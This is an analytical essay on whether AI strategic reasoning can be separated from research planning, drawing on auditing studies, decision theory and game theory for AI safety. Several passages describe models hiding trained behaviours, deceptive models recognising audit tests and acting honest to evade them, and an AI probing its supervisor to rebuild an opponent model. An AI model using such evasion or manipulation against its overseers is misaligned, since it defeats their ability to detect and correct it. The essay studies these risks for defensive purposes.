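# Can strategic reasoning be separated from the planning that research requires?

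## What the two kinds of reasoning are and what separating them would mean

Strategic reasoning is choosing actions by predicting how others with their own aims will respond, including to one's own plan. Research planning is choosing experiments, ranking research directions and deciding what to do after each result. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an AI system could be very good at research planning and still be poor at strategic reasoning.

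Two laboratory studies illustrate the contrast. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) used a machine-learning model to pick which enzyme variants to make and measure next. Varying five positions in the enzyme allowed about 3.2 million sequences, and they began by measuring 216 random ones. From these the model learned to predict how well a sequence would perform and how uncertain each prediction was. A selection rule then ranked the sequences, weighing high predictions against high uncertainty, and the chemists made and measured the top 90. They did this twice. The yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%, although they measured only about 0.01% of the possible sequences.

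In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI system choose a different kind of test. They made 56 versions of a language model, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An investigator agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, used the answers to decide what to try next, and then submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with a version, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding the most effective tool raised this to 58.0%.

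A chemist improving an enzyme and an investigator auditing a model both test, read the result, revise and test again. An enzyme variant gives the same yield, apart from measurement noise, whatever the chemist hopes to find, but a model with something to hide may base its answer on what it thinks the question is for. The AuditBench models are a mild case, since training gave them a habit of not confessing and nothing in the set-up requires them to work out what the investigator is after. A model that deliberately hid its aims could choose each answer by anticipating the investigator's next question.

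An AI that can do research but can't outwit people could be useful for making AI safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He would therefore like AI systems to do much of the alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. But he warns that a system with bad aims might sabotage the research, withhold its best work or manipulate its supervisors. These are all harder for a system that cannot predict what its supervisors will notice. Restricted designs are appealing for this reason. One example is Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an AI barred from modelling minds in detail but very good with material objects.

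### Strategic reasoning

Published definitions agree that strategic reasoning involves predicting what others will do, but differ on whether it includes influencing them. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define it as choosing the best course of action by predicting others' actions and adapting to them. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as a Mastermind*, include influencing others' actions, and contrast strategic reasoning with solving a static problem or making a decision alone. Influence makes the task harder because the prediction must account for how others will respond to the plan itself. For example, a buyer who opens with a low offer has to consider what the seller will infer from it.

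A strategist needs an opponent model, which is a representation of what another agent wants, believes and will do, and uses it to choose an action. In poker, this is an estimate of a rival's cards and temperament. The strategist must also anticipate reactions, such as how the rival will respond to a large bet. Because the rival adapts, the strategist must often pursue a long plan against resistance, repairing it as the other side tries to break it. Zhang and colleagues also count cooperative settings, so the opponent need not be hostile. For example, two drivers meeting on a narrow road reason strategically when each guesses which way the other will pull over.

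### Research planning

The smallest part of research planning is choosing an experiment. Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, test AI agents on this task in six campaigns built on published laboratory data. In one, the agent looks for better nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA or RNA. It may measure 96 designs in each of four rounds, for a total of 1.9% of the 20,000 candidates. Wen and Liu describe the laboratory as a hidden function *f*. The agent submits a batch of designs, receives the value of *f* for each, and uses those values to choose the next batch. The function stays fixed throughout. This is planning against nature, in which the outcome is uncertain but nothing in the environment acts in response to the planner's aims. A common measure of how well an experiment is chosen is expected information gain, the amount by which the experiment will reduce uncertainty about the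 hypotheses on average.

Ranking research directions is the same activity with slower feedback. A laboratory head choosing between two families of enzymes may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good, and sometimes nobody ever learns. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from what he calls conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it, and he considers humanity's record in conceptual research much weaker. Working scientists also reason strategically when they race rivals to publish or guess what a grant committee would like to hear, but not when they pick the next enzyme variant.

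This distinction is less clear in alignment research. To design a test for a hidden behaviour, a researcher has to ask what a system with that behaviour would do when tested, so predicting how an AI might deceive is part of choosing the experiment. Carlsmith grants that alignment research covers a wider and more dangerous range of subjects than narrow science does, including human psychology, game theory and computer security.

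Strategic reasoning can't be identified by the length of its plans, because long plans occur in both kinds of work. Wen and Liu estimate that the nuclease campaign, which involves no opponent, would take a human expert ten hours, whereas a bluff is strategic even though it takes only one move. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) measured the demands of looking ahead and reading the opponent separately in 50 computer-generated betting games for two players. One score measures how much the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds, and another measures how much it depends on who the opponent is. No two of the five scores they gave each game correlated more strongly than 0.50, so a game can require a lot of looking ahead and little reading of the opponent. The two measures are not completely separate, because "the rest of the deal" includes the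 opponent's later moves.

### Theory of mind, deception, and what a system can do

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from those mental states. For example, a person uses it when they expect a friend to look for her keys where she left them, even though her brother has since moved them. People use theory of mind to teach and comfort others as well as to outwit them, so a system could have it and still be a poor strategist.

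For deception, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer a definition exact enough to apply to a worked case. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim when:

- S intends to bring about T's decision;
- T believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- S does not believe the claim.

Belief and intention can be defined by behaviour. On this approach, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if it acted in order to bring that effect about, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place.

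Their main example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and then attacks or holds off. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T holds off, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. At one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S bluffs because it gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. T knows that nine defenders in ten are strong, so it expects 0.9 from holding off and 0.1 from attacking, and it holds off. When S is weak, T is acting on the false belief that S is strong, and S defends in order to bring this about.

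The definition does not count accidentally misleading someone as deception. A submarine misleads its partner without deceiving it if noise garbles its correct message about a minefield, as does a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call in good faith. Oddly, under this definition even a strong S does not count as believing that it is strong, because it defends whether or not it is strong. Ward and colleagues themselves warn that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs.

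These conditions do not mention theory of mind, and this matters most for separability. Ward and colleagues chose behavioural definitions to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have it. A program that had learned by trial and error to defend every time might count as a deceiver even if it had no representation of T's beliefs. So lacking theory of mind would not guarantee that a system was honest. It would probably only make the system clumsy at deceiving in situations it had never practised.

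Capability is what a system is able to do, and disposition is what it tends to do. A research assistant that has never manipulated anyone may be unable to, or may never have tried. Carlsmith admits that the line can blur and suggests a workable test. If a system would do a task well given a different prompt or a small amount of extra training, it was probably capable of the task before. Before they were trained not to confess, many of the AuditBench models readily described their hidden behaviour when asked. Afterwards they rarely did, which an observer could easily mistake for inability. But the tool that helped the investigator most had the models continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and it worked often enough to suggest that the training had changed what they tended to say more than what they could say. Those who want an assistant that cannot outwit people want it to lack that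 capability, and good behaviour on an ordinary test is only weak evidence that the capability is missing.

### Five senses of "separable"

People who call two abilities separable may mean any of these:

1. They differ in definition. Measuring a nuclease involves no opponent and playing poker does, even if a single program does both.
2. They are dissociable in performance, meaning that one can be impaired or absent while the other is intact. An AI agent runs an excellent enzyme campaign and falls for every bluff.
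3. Different parts carry them out. Disabling one group of components in a network spoils its answers about what people believe and leaves its algebra alone.
4. A system learns them independently. A month of poker practice makes it better at poker and no better at designing experiments.
5. One is removable without being rebuilt from what remains. Engineers take out the ability to model opponents, and the system does not work it out afresh when a task would reward it.

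Evidence for one of these kinds of separation is often weak evidence for the others. Adding up a bill and adding up votes are different tasks by definition, but they use the same skill. Performance can also differ within what most people would call a single ability. Wen and Liu grade each campaign twice, once on the good designs the agent found and once on how well its final model ranks designs it never measured. Both grades belong to research planning, yet some agents rank well and find too few good designs, and others do the reverse. Even simple procedures can pass on one grade and fail on the other. In a campaign on biological sensors, a rule that ignored its own measurements beat the discovery threshold by 10% and missed the prediction threshold by 30%. In a catalyst campaign, a standard optimisation method beat the prediction threshold by 7% and missed the discovery threshold by 43%.

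If a system succeeds at one task and fails at another (a single dissociation), the failed task may just have been harder. A double dissociation, in which another system shows the reverse pattern, makes that explanation much less likely, but it doesn't rule out unequal practice. Two copies of one program, trained on different material, could each do better at a different task while using the same mechanisms for both.

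Even if a system uses separate parts for strategic reasoning and research planning, it may not learn the two separately, since the same training may strengthen both parts. Evidence that they are learned separately also wouldn't show that the parts are separate. Practicing poker might fail to improve a system's experimental design only because what it learned was about poker, even though it uses the same components to plan in both cases.

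Safety depends mainly on lasting removal of strategic reasoning, which is the hardest kind of separability to show. Suppose engineers find and disable the components that track other people's beliefs. The system still has its logic, its knowledge of how negotiations and quarrels tend to go, and its skill at choosing experiments. It could study its supervisor as it would any unknown mechanism, varying what it says, recording what happens, and using the results to build a working opponent model. If this rebuilding took a week, a short test after disabling the components would miss it.

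### The general-faculty view and the separability view

The general-faculty view holds that strategic reasoning and research planning are one problem-solving ability applied to different subjects. On this view, predicting people is like predicting anything else, and a planner that can find one good enzyme among millions can also work out how to outmanoeuvre a person, given enough facts about them. Someone who holds this view can accept that the two are defined differently and that a system may do better at one than the other, but will attribute the gap to missing knowledge, practice or inclination. The view rules out a system that remains a first-rate researcher but remains unable to strategise, however much it has to gain.

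On the separability view, modelling other minds is a distinct ability that a capable researcher, human or artificial, could lack. Unlike enzymes, other minds make predictions, including about whoever is predicting them. Dealing with that may take mechanisms or practice that research on enzymes never provides. Both abilities may well draw on memory, arithmetic and looking several steps ahead. The view is compatible with this as long as what they share is not enough on its own for outwitting people.

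A person can also accept that the two kinds of reasoning are separable in protein design but not in alignment research, because they believe an investigator who cannot think like a deceiver will not know where to look. A defender of separability could reply that a researcher might learn facts about how AI systems deceive without becoming skilled at deceiving people, much as a parasitologist learns how parasites exploit their hosts.

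## Planning against nature and planning against an opponent in formal theory

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished two kinds of adversary, which he named after two devils from theology. The Manichaean devil wants to win, and will bluff and change tactics to do it. The Augustinian devil is only disorder and human ignorance. It can be very hard to understand, but it doesn't change to confuse someone who has understood it. Wiener thought scientists face the Augustinian kind. A physicist can repeat an experiment for years without fearing that nature will discover the method and change its behavior in response. The physicist's success therefore depends on their best moments, while a chess player's worst moments matter more because an alert opponent will exploit any mistake.

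Wiener also made a claim about people that resembles the separability view. He thought scientists have to treat nature as an honourable enemy to work well, and that this habit makes them easy for unprincipled people to fool. His evidence was thin (he mentioned that he did good science and played careless chess), and scientists who are trusting by habit may still be able to reason strategically. But mathematicians have built separate theories for planning against nature and planning against an opponent. According to *Philosophy of Game Theory*, decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, whose likelihoods come from outside the problem. In game theory, each player has to work out the likelihoods by asking how the other players will reason.

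### What an experiment is worth

Dennis Lindley proposed the standard measure of an experiment's worth in 1956. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, had in mind experiments that people run to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. His measure is the expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)]

Here θ is what the researcher wants to know, ξ is the design of the experiment and y is its result. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. For a fair coin toss, it is one bit. The first term is the uncertainty before the experiment. The second is the uncertainty the researcher expects to remain afterwards, averaged over the possible results.

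To compute this, a researcher needs only a prior, which is the probability of each answer before the experiment, and a model of how likely each result would be if a given answer were true. For a series of experiments, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the researcher chooses the design with the highest expected gain, runs it, updates the probabilities, and chooses again. The expected gains of the steps add up to the expected gain of the whole series.

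To rank research directions, a researcher also has to value the information each would yield, because some bits are worth more than others. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that Lindley later placed his measure, expected information gain, inside a wider theory of design in which the researcher can aim for payoffs other than information. In that theory, the value of information is the expected payoff of the best plan that uses the result, minus that of the best plan without it. The two measures agree in one special case, where the researcher has to announce a probability for each answer and scores the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The expected information gain then equals the expected improvement in that score. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with supplying this kind of justification in 1979, since Lindley's own reasons did not come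 from decision theory.

The measures can also give different results. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses the tiger game from earlier work, in which a player faces two doors. The player gains 10 by opening the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 by opening the one with a tiger. On each turn the player can open a door or give up 1 to listen for a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. At even odds, one growl provides about 0.39 bits of information. But it makes the player only 85% sure, and opening a door at those odds yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. The player should open a door only when at least 90% sure. With two turns left, the growl is worth nothing because the player will listen again whichever side it comes from.

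With three turns left, the player can listen twice. The two growls agree 74.5% of the time, and when they do, the player is 97% sure where the tiger is. Opening the other door then has an expected reward of about 6.7. The whole plan averages 2.72, compared with −3 for a deaf player, who can do no better than listen three times. A laboratory head choosing between two families of enzymes has the same kind of problem. A pilot study may be valuable only as the first of three, so the head has to compare whole plans, including what to do after each result.

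None of these calculations refers to anyone else's aims. Formal theory can therefore state the problem of research planning completely without a model of an opponent, so research planning can be defined separately from strategic reasoning.

### A test that its subject can recognise

An auditor examining a language model may need more than this. Suppose the model is deceptive or honest, each with probability 0.5, so the auditor starts with one bit of uncertainty. A deceptive model fails a certain test with probability 0.9, and an honest one with probability 0.1.

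Half of all models will fail, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If a model fails, the probability that it is deceptive is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and if it passes, the probability is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Either way the auditor is 90% sure, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The test therefore yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information.

Now suppose a deceptive model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves as an honest one would. Such a model fails with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 18% of all models fail. A fail now raises the probability of deception to 0.13/0.18 ≈ 0.72, and a pass lowers it only to 0.37/0.82 ≈ 0.45. The remaining uncertainty is 0.85 bits after a fail and 0.99 bits after a pass, averaging 0.18 × 0.85 + 0.82 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97 bits. The test's yield therefore drops to about 0.03 bits.

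| | No recognition | 80% recognition | 20% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a deceptive model fails | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Chance that any model fails | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Probability of deception after a fail | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Probability of deception after a pass | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Average uncertainty left (bits) | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

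An auditor who doesn't know about the recognition is worse off than these figures suggest. They still expect to gain 0.53 bits of information, and they take a pass to mean a 10% chance of deception when the true chance is 45%. Rainforth and colleagues warn more generally that the method is only as good as the researcher's model of how results arise.

Suppose the auditor knows that something is wrong and tries to repair the test. Making it catch 99% instead of 90% of the deceptive models that fail to recognise it raises the yield only from 0.03 to 0.04 bits, because most deceptive models do recognise it. Disguising the test so that recognition falls from 80% to 20% raises the yield to 0.33 bits (last column of the table). But to disguise the test, the auditor has to know what gives it away, which requires a model of how the subject recognises tests.

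How much of an opponent model this requires depends on the subject. If recognition is a fixed habit, the auditor can treat it like a fault in an instrument. The auditor could take models known to be deceptive, such as those Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench, vary the test's wording and format, and record which versions they pass. This is ordinary research planning, and it produces a table of recognition rates without an account of what the subject wants. If the subject reasons about what an auditor would try next, the table goes out of date, and the auditor has to reason strategically to predict what the subject will do. The example therefore shows that some experiments need a model of the subject, but not that building such a model always requires strategic reasoning.

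Statisticians can hedge against a wrong model without studying whoever or whatever produces the data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of experiment as a game against a hostile nature. The experimenter picks a policy, which assigns a probability to each design. Nature sees the policy, but not the design actually drawn, and chooses the data-generating process that makes the experiment least informative. Without a limit, nature could make the results independent of the quantity the experimenter wants to learn, and every experiment would yield zero information. The experimenter therefore limits how far the real process may depart from the assumed one.

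The budget fixes a number α between 0 and 1, and the experimenter raises the probability of each result to the power α, which makes the update smaller than usual. With α = 0.5, a pass on the original test would lower the probability of deception to 25% instead of 10%. This is safer, but still well below the correct figure of 45% when 80% of deceptive models recognise the test. Abdulsamad and colleagues say the experimenter chooses α in advance, based on trust in the model. The hostile nature they assume is a device for being careful and has no aims. It gives an auditor some protection against an unknown subject, but it doesn't identify which features of a test let the subject recognise it.

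### Minimax and equilibrium

Game theory deals with adversaries whose aims are real. Suppose the auditor has time for one test and a choice of two. An unprepared deceptive model fails the strong test 90% of the time and the weak test 50% of the time. It can prepare for only one of them, and then fails that one 10% of the time. The auditor wants to catch it and it wants to escape, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The chances of catching it are:

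| | Model prepared for the strong test | Model prepared for the weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor runs the strong test | 10% | 90% |
| Auditor runs the weak test | 50% | 10% |

If the subject couldn't prepare, the auditor would always run the strong test. But this model can prepare, and an auditor who always runs the strong test will catch a well-prepared model only 10% of the time. Always running the weak test is no better. The minimax approach is to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. If the auditor runs the strong test with probability p, the chance of catching a model prepared for the strong test is 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p), and the chance of catching one prepared for the weak test is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Both are about 37% when p = 1/3, and any other p makes one of them lower. So the auditor should run the strong test only a third of the time, because the model has more reason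 to prepare for it.

By the same arithmetic, the model should prepare for the strong test two-thirds of the time. The two policies form an equilibrium, like the one in which Ward and colleagues' weak defender bluffs. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player game of pure conflict, the best result one side can guarantee itself equals the lowest result the other side can hold it to.

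The auditor found the policy from the payoffs alone, without knowing the model's temperament or history and with no theory of mind beyond the assumption that its goal is to escape. This supports the general-faculty view, because a system with excellent mathematics and no understanding of people could solve this game as easily as it solves a problem in chemistry. But someone had to write down the payoff table first, and an auditor of a real AI system rarely knows which tests the system can prepare for, how well preparation works, or even whether its goal is to escape.

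Equilibrium is a weaker guide outside games of pure conflict. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that a game may have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them. An equilibrium also does not specify what to do if the other players depart from it.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, started from the view that a probability expresses a person's own degree of belief. They therefore treated a game as a decision under uncertainty about what the opponent will do, and thought a player should not look for an equilibrium. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, explains that on their view a player should assign probabilities to the others' moves and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. The theory of rational choice does not dictate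 what those probabilities should be. Whether the other players are rational, and whether they take this player to be rational, are questions of fact, and a player should use all the evidence about how they have behaved. Players who follow this advice may well not reach an equilibrium.

This changes which features of a game matter. Kadane and Larkey found that the usual distinctions between two-player and many-player games, and between games of pure conflict and others, were unimportant. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly became more important, which makes sense if prediction is the whole problem, because repeated play supplies evidence about the opponent.

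In his reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that Kadane and Larkey were discarding the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. *Common reasoning in games* explains that standard game theory goes further and assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Harsanyi added that the theory can help someone form reasonable expectations even about players who are not fully rational.

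The auditor's choice of test shows where Harsanyi disagrees with Kadane and Larkey. An auditor who follows Kadane and Larkey starts with a probability q that the model has prepared for the strong test. The strong test catches the model with probability 0.9 − 0.8q and the weak test with probability 0.1 + 0.4q, so the strong test is better whenever q is below two-thirds. An auditor who has no idea what the model has prepared for and sets q at one half should run the strong test and expect it to succeed 50% of the time. But a model that can follow this reasoning will prepare for the strong test, which will then catch it only 10% of the time. In Harsanyi's view, an auditor facing a rational model is not justified in setting q at one half, because two-thirds is the only value consistent with the reasoning of both the auditor and the model.

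Kadane and Larkey have a good answer when the opponent isn't so clever. Suppose records show that models like this one prepare for the weak test nine times out of ten. An auditor who trusts the records and always runs the strong test will catch 82% of these models. The equilibrium policy catches 37% whatever the model does, so an auditor who uses it gives up more than half the catches to guard against reasoning the model may be incapable of.

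Kadane and Larkey's claim only partly supports the general-faculty view. They show that one rule, maximising expected payoff, applies to both enzymes and opponents. But under that rule, all the difficulty of facing an opponent lies in finding the probabilities, which the rule does not provide, so a system could apply it perfectly and still predict people badly. Harsanyi's reply is, if anything, a bigger problem for a safe research assistant. If a reasoner can work out good predictions from the other side's options and aims, then withholding evidence of people's past behaviour will not stop it from predicting them, at least where people act sensibly and the situation is simple enough to write down.

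### Planning with a model of the other planner

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extend Kadane and Larkey's approach to planning over many steps. They begin with the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard formal description of one agent acting under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, how each action changes the state, what the agent may observe, and the reward. The agent can't see the state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and revises these probabilities after every observation. The tiger game and a campaign of experiments are both POMDPs.

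A POMDP can represent other agents only as noise. Suppose a second player also hears growls and opens doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. The first player might assume, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi do, that the other opens a door at random on one turn in five. Two agreeing growls then make the first player about 95% sure where the tiger is, instead of 97%, because the tiger may have moved between them. But the other player actually opens a door when they are confident where the tiger is, which depends on what they have heard. A player who treats them as noise also can't learn their habits over repeated turns.

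In an interactive POMDP, an agent is uncertain about both the physical world and the other agent, so each possible state combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent. Some models are simple, such as a fixed probability for each action. Others, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call intentional, give the other agent beliefs, preferences and rational choice, and so are opponent models in the full sense. Unlike a solitary planner, the agent must use the model to predict what the other agent did after each turn. It must also work out what the other agent probably observed and how this changed that agent's beliefs. In the two-player tiger game, a creaking door gives a clue to the other player's action that is correct 90% of the time.

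Since the other agent's beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, the models nest infinitely. No program can compute the exact solution to the infinite version in finite time, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent models others as level-0 agents, a level-2 agent may model them as level-1 agents, and so on. An agent at any finite level can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Adding levels never fully solves this, because a perfect strategist would have to model an opponent who is modelling that strategist, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A planner facing nature, such as a chemist studying an enzyme, does not have this problem because nature does not model the planner.

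In this framework, an agent can manipulate another's beliefs only by changing something the other will observe. Bluffing needs no special rule because, if a level-1 agent gains when the other believes something false, its ordinary search for a good plan will pick out actions that produce that belief.

In this framework, strategic reasoning thus requires planning, but not the reverse. An agent can solve POMDPs with no ability to model others, as a level-0 agent does. A strategist predicts an opponent by solving the opponent's planning problem, then uses the same solver on its own problem with those predictions filled in. This favours the general-faculty view, because a first-rate planner already has the solver that intentional models need. It may still lack the information that goes into those models, namely what the other agent wants, can observe, and believes so far. The separability view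 has to rest on the claim that a good researcher need not have this information and could not easily acquire it.

One variant gives the separability view more support. The method in *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) first predicts the other agent's strategy with a separate calculation, then passes the result to an ordinary one-agent planner. This saves a lot of computation but assumes that the other agent can see the state of the world perfectly. An engineer could delete the predictor and leave a working planner that treats other agents as noise. But the predictor is a planning calculation made from the other agent's point of view, so the remaining planner might be able to rebuild it if given a description of that agent.

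### How hard each kind of planning is

If strategic planning belonged to a much harder class of problems than research planning, that would be a reason to expect the two to be separable. Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

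In *Games Against Nature* (1985), Christos Papadimitriou considered games in which a player alternates moves with nature, whose moves are coin tosses, and asked whether the player can win more than half the time. This is as hard to compute as whether a player can beat a perfect opponent in games of the same form. Both problems are among the hardest in PSPACE.

The comparison is similar for POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard for their finitely nested strategist, as it is for an agent alone. With no limit on the number of steps, both problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. But the strategist has more problems to solve. If it considers at most M models at each level and reasons to level l, it has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With 10 models per level and three levels, that is about 1,000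 planning problems instead of one.

*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that the memory and time needed for planning grow exponentially with the number of agents. A good approximate method could handle an agent interacting with at most four others, unless the problem had some special structure to exploit.

The clearest jump in difficulty occurs in a setting without conflict. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for a team is complete for NEXP, a class that researchers believe to be far harder than PSPACE, even when the team has only two members and both want the same thing. The problem is this hard because each member sees different things and has to act without knowing what the other has seen.

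Planning research also takes a lot of computing. Rainforth and colleagues explain that a computer usually can't calculate expected information gain exactly, because estimating the average over possible results requires a separate estimate for each result. With the basic method, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

These results give no strong reason to think that a system could do research planning but not strategic planning. They describe the worst case, and neither people nor AI systems solve either kind of problem exactly. They do suggest that a capable planner with limited computing power would lose track of opponents who reason several levels deep, or of many people at once, well before it had trouble with a single person whose aims it knew.

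### One search method for chess and algebra

Two programs from the AI company DeepMind show how far a planning method can carry over in practice. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat the strongest earlier programs. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses the network to choose which continuations to explore and to judge the positions they reach. The network is then trained on the moves the search favoured and the results of the games.

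In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues used the same approach for AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). They made the problem a one-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple array from it and corresponds to one multiplication in the resulting method. The player loses a point for each move and tries to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. For four-by-four matrices, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best method known until then.

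AlphaZero's search accounts for the opponent simply by reversing the sign of its estimate at each turn, because a position that is good for one side is equally bad for the other. A search with only one player doesn't need this step. Fawzi and colleagues had to make other changes, including to the network's design and to how the search samples moves, since there are far too many possible moves to list. They made these changes to suit the mathematics, and the changes had little to do with removing an opponent. At the level of the algorithm, then, looking ahead against an adversary and looking ahead in a mathematical search are nearly the same skill, as the general-faculty view would predict.

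DeepMind trained a separate network for each board game and another for matrix multiplication. The chess network held nothing useful for multiplying matrices, and AlphaTensor's trained network was an excellent mathematical searcher that could not play chess. An engineer with the training method and the rules of chess could soon produce a strong chess player, however. The two skills are therefore separate in the trained systems, but someone with the method can easily add the missing one. Neither program could do this for itself, because people chose the game and ran the training.

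Chess is also a narrow test of strategic reasoning. Both players see the whole board, and AlphaZero assumes that its opponent chooses moves as it would. It doesn't track what a particular opponent believes and can't exploit gaps in that opponent's knowledge. This kind of search isn't enough when information is hidden, as in the auditor's choice of test. At equilibrium both tests catch the model 37% of the time, so comparing the value of each move doesn't show that the auditor should run the strong test one time in three. An auditor who always ran the same test would soon become predictable.

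AlphaZero and AlphaTensor also don't show what happens when one network learns both kinds of task, because their developers trained them separately. A language model learns chemistry, negotiation and lying from the same body of text, with a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It may store what it learns about people separately from what it learns about molecules, or it may use the same components to predict both.

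## Arguments that planning is one general faculty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a network that learns to solve hard problems in one subject to acquire methods that also work in others. He compares this to training a system to drive red cars. If it became very good at this, it could also drive blue ones, because driving skill does not depend on the car's color. A developer might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

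Yudkowsky made this comparison in September 2021, in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about whether AI could do alignment research before it became able to take power from people. Ngo thought it probably could. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was one of the most dangerous jobs to give an AI, because it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

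### Why training might produce a shared method

Yudkowsky argues that a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and that a few patterns that work across all of them are easier to find than a separate solution for each. He therefore expects training to find the shared patterns first, which the system can then apply to problems that weren't in its training. As evidence, he noted that people can design cars even though they have no part of the brain for it, as they do for vision. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which had a simpler design than he had thought necessary and abilities that carried over to more subjects.

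Ngo asked whether an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without having any aims in the real world, and Yudkowsky agreed that it might. A program might prove a hard theorem by combining a huge stock of memorised patterns with a search like AlphaZero's, and never develop abilities that extend to people. But they identified three ways in which science differs from proving theorems. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world. And they have to think up experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose result will depend on which hypothesis is true.

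Yudkowsky thought an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed data it had no part in producing, such as the records of a particle collider. This would remove the need to choose actions for their effects, but also most of the planning that research requires.

His point about experiments is consistent with the formal theory, in which research planners and strategists use the same search method. But that method does not by itself provide a model of the opponent.

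Yudkowsky considered whether someone could build an AI that was good only at designing molecular machines, and not superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. "Perhaps, but not by default," he answered. He thought it would take deliberate work that he did not know how to do, and that developers would reach dangerous AI sooner by easier methods. This is a weaker claim than saying the two abilities are inseparable. He even expected that the first workable way of using very capable AI would mostly involve keeping it from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need, an idea close to the designs that avoid modelling minds.

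### Ngo's objections

Ngo argued that what a system becomes good at depends on what its training rewards. Evolution prepared human brains far more for competing with other people than for science. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would overestimate the gap until he knew what the two abilities had in common.

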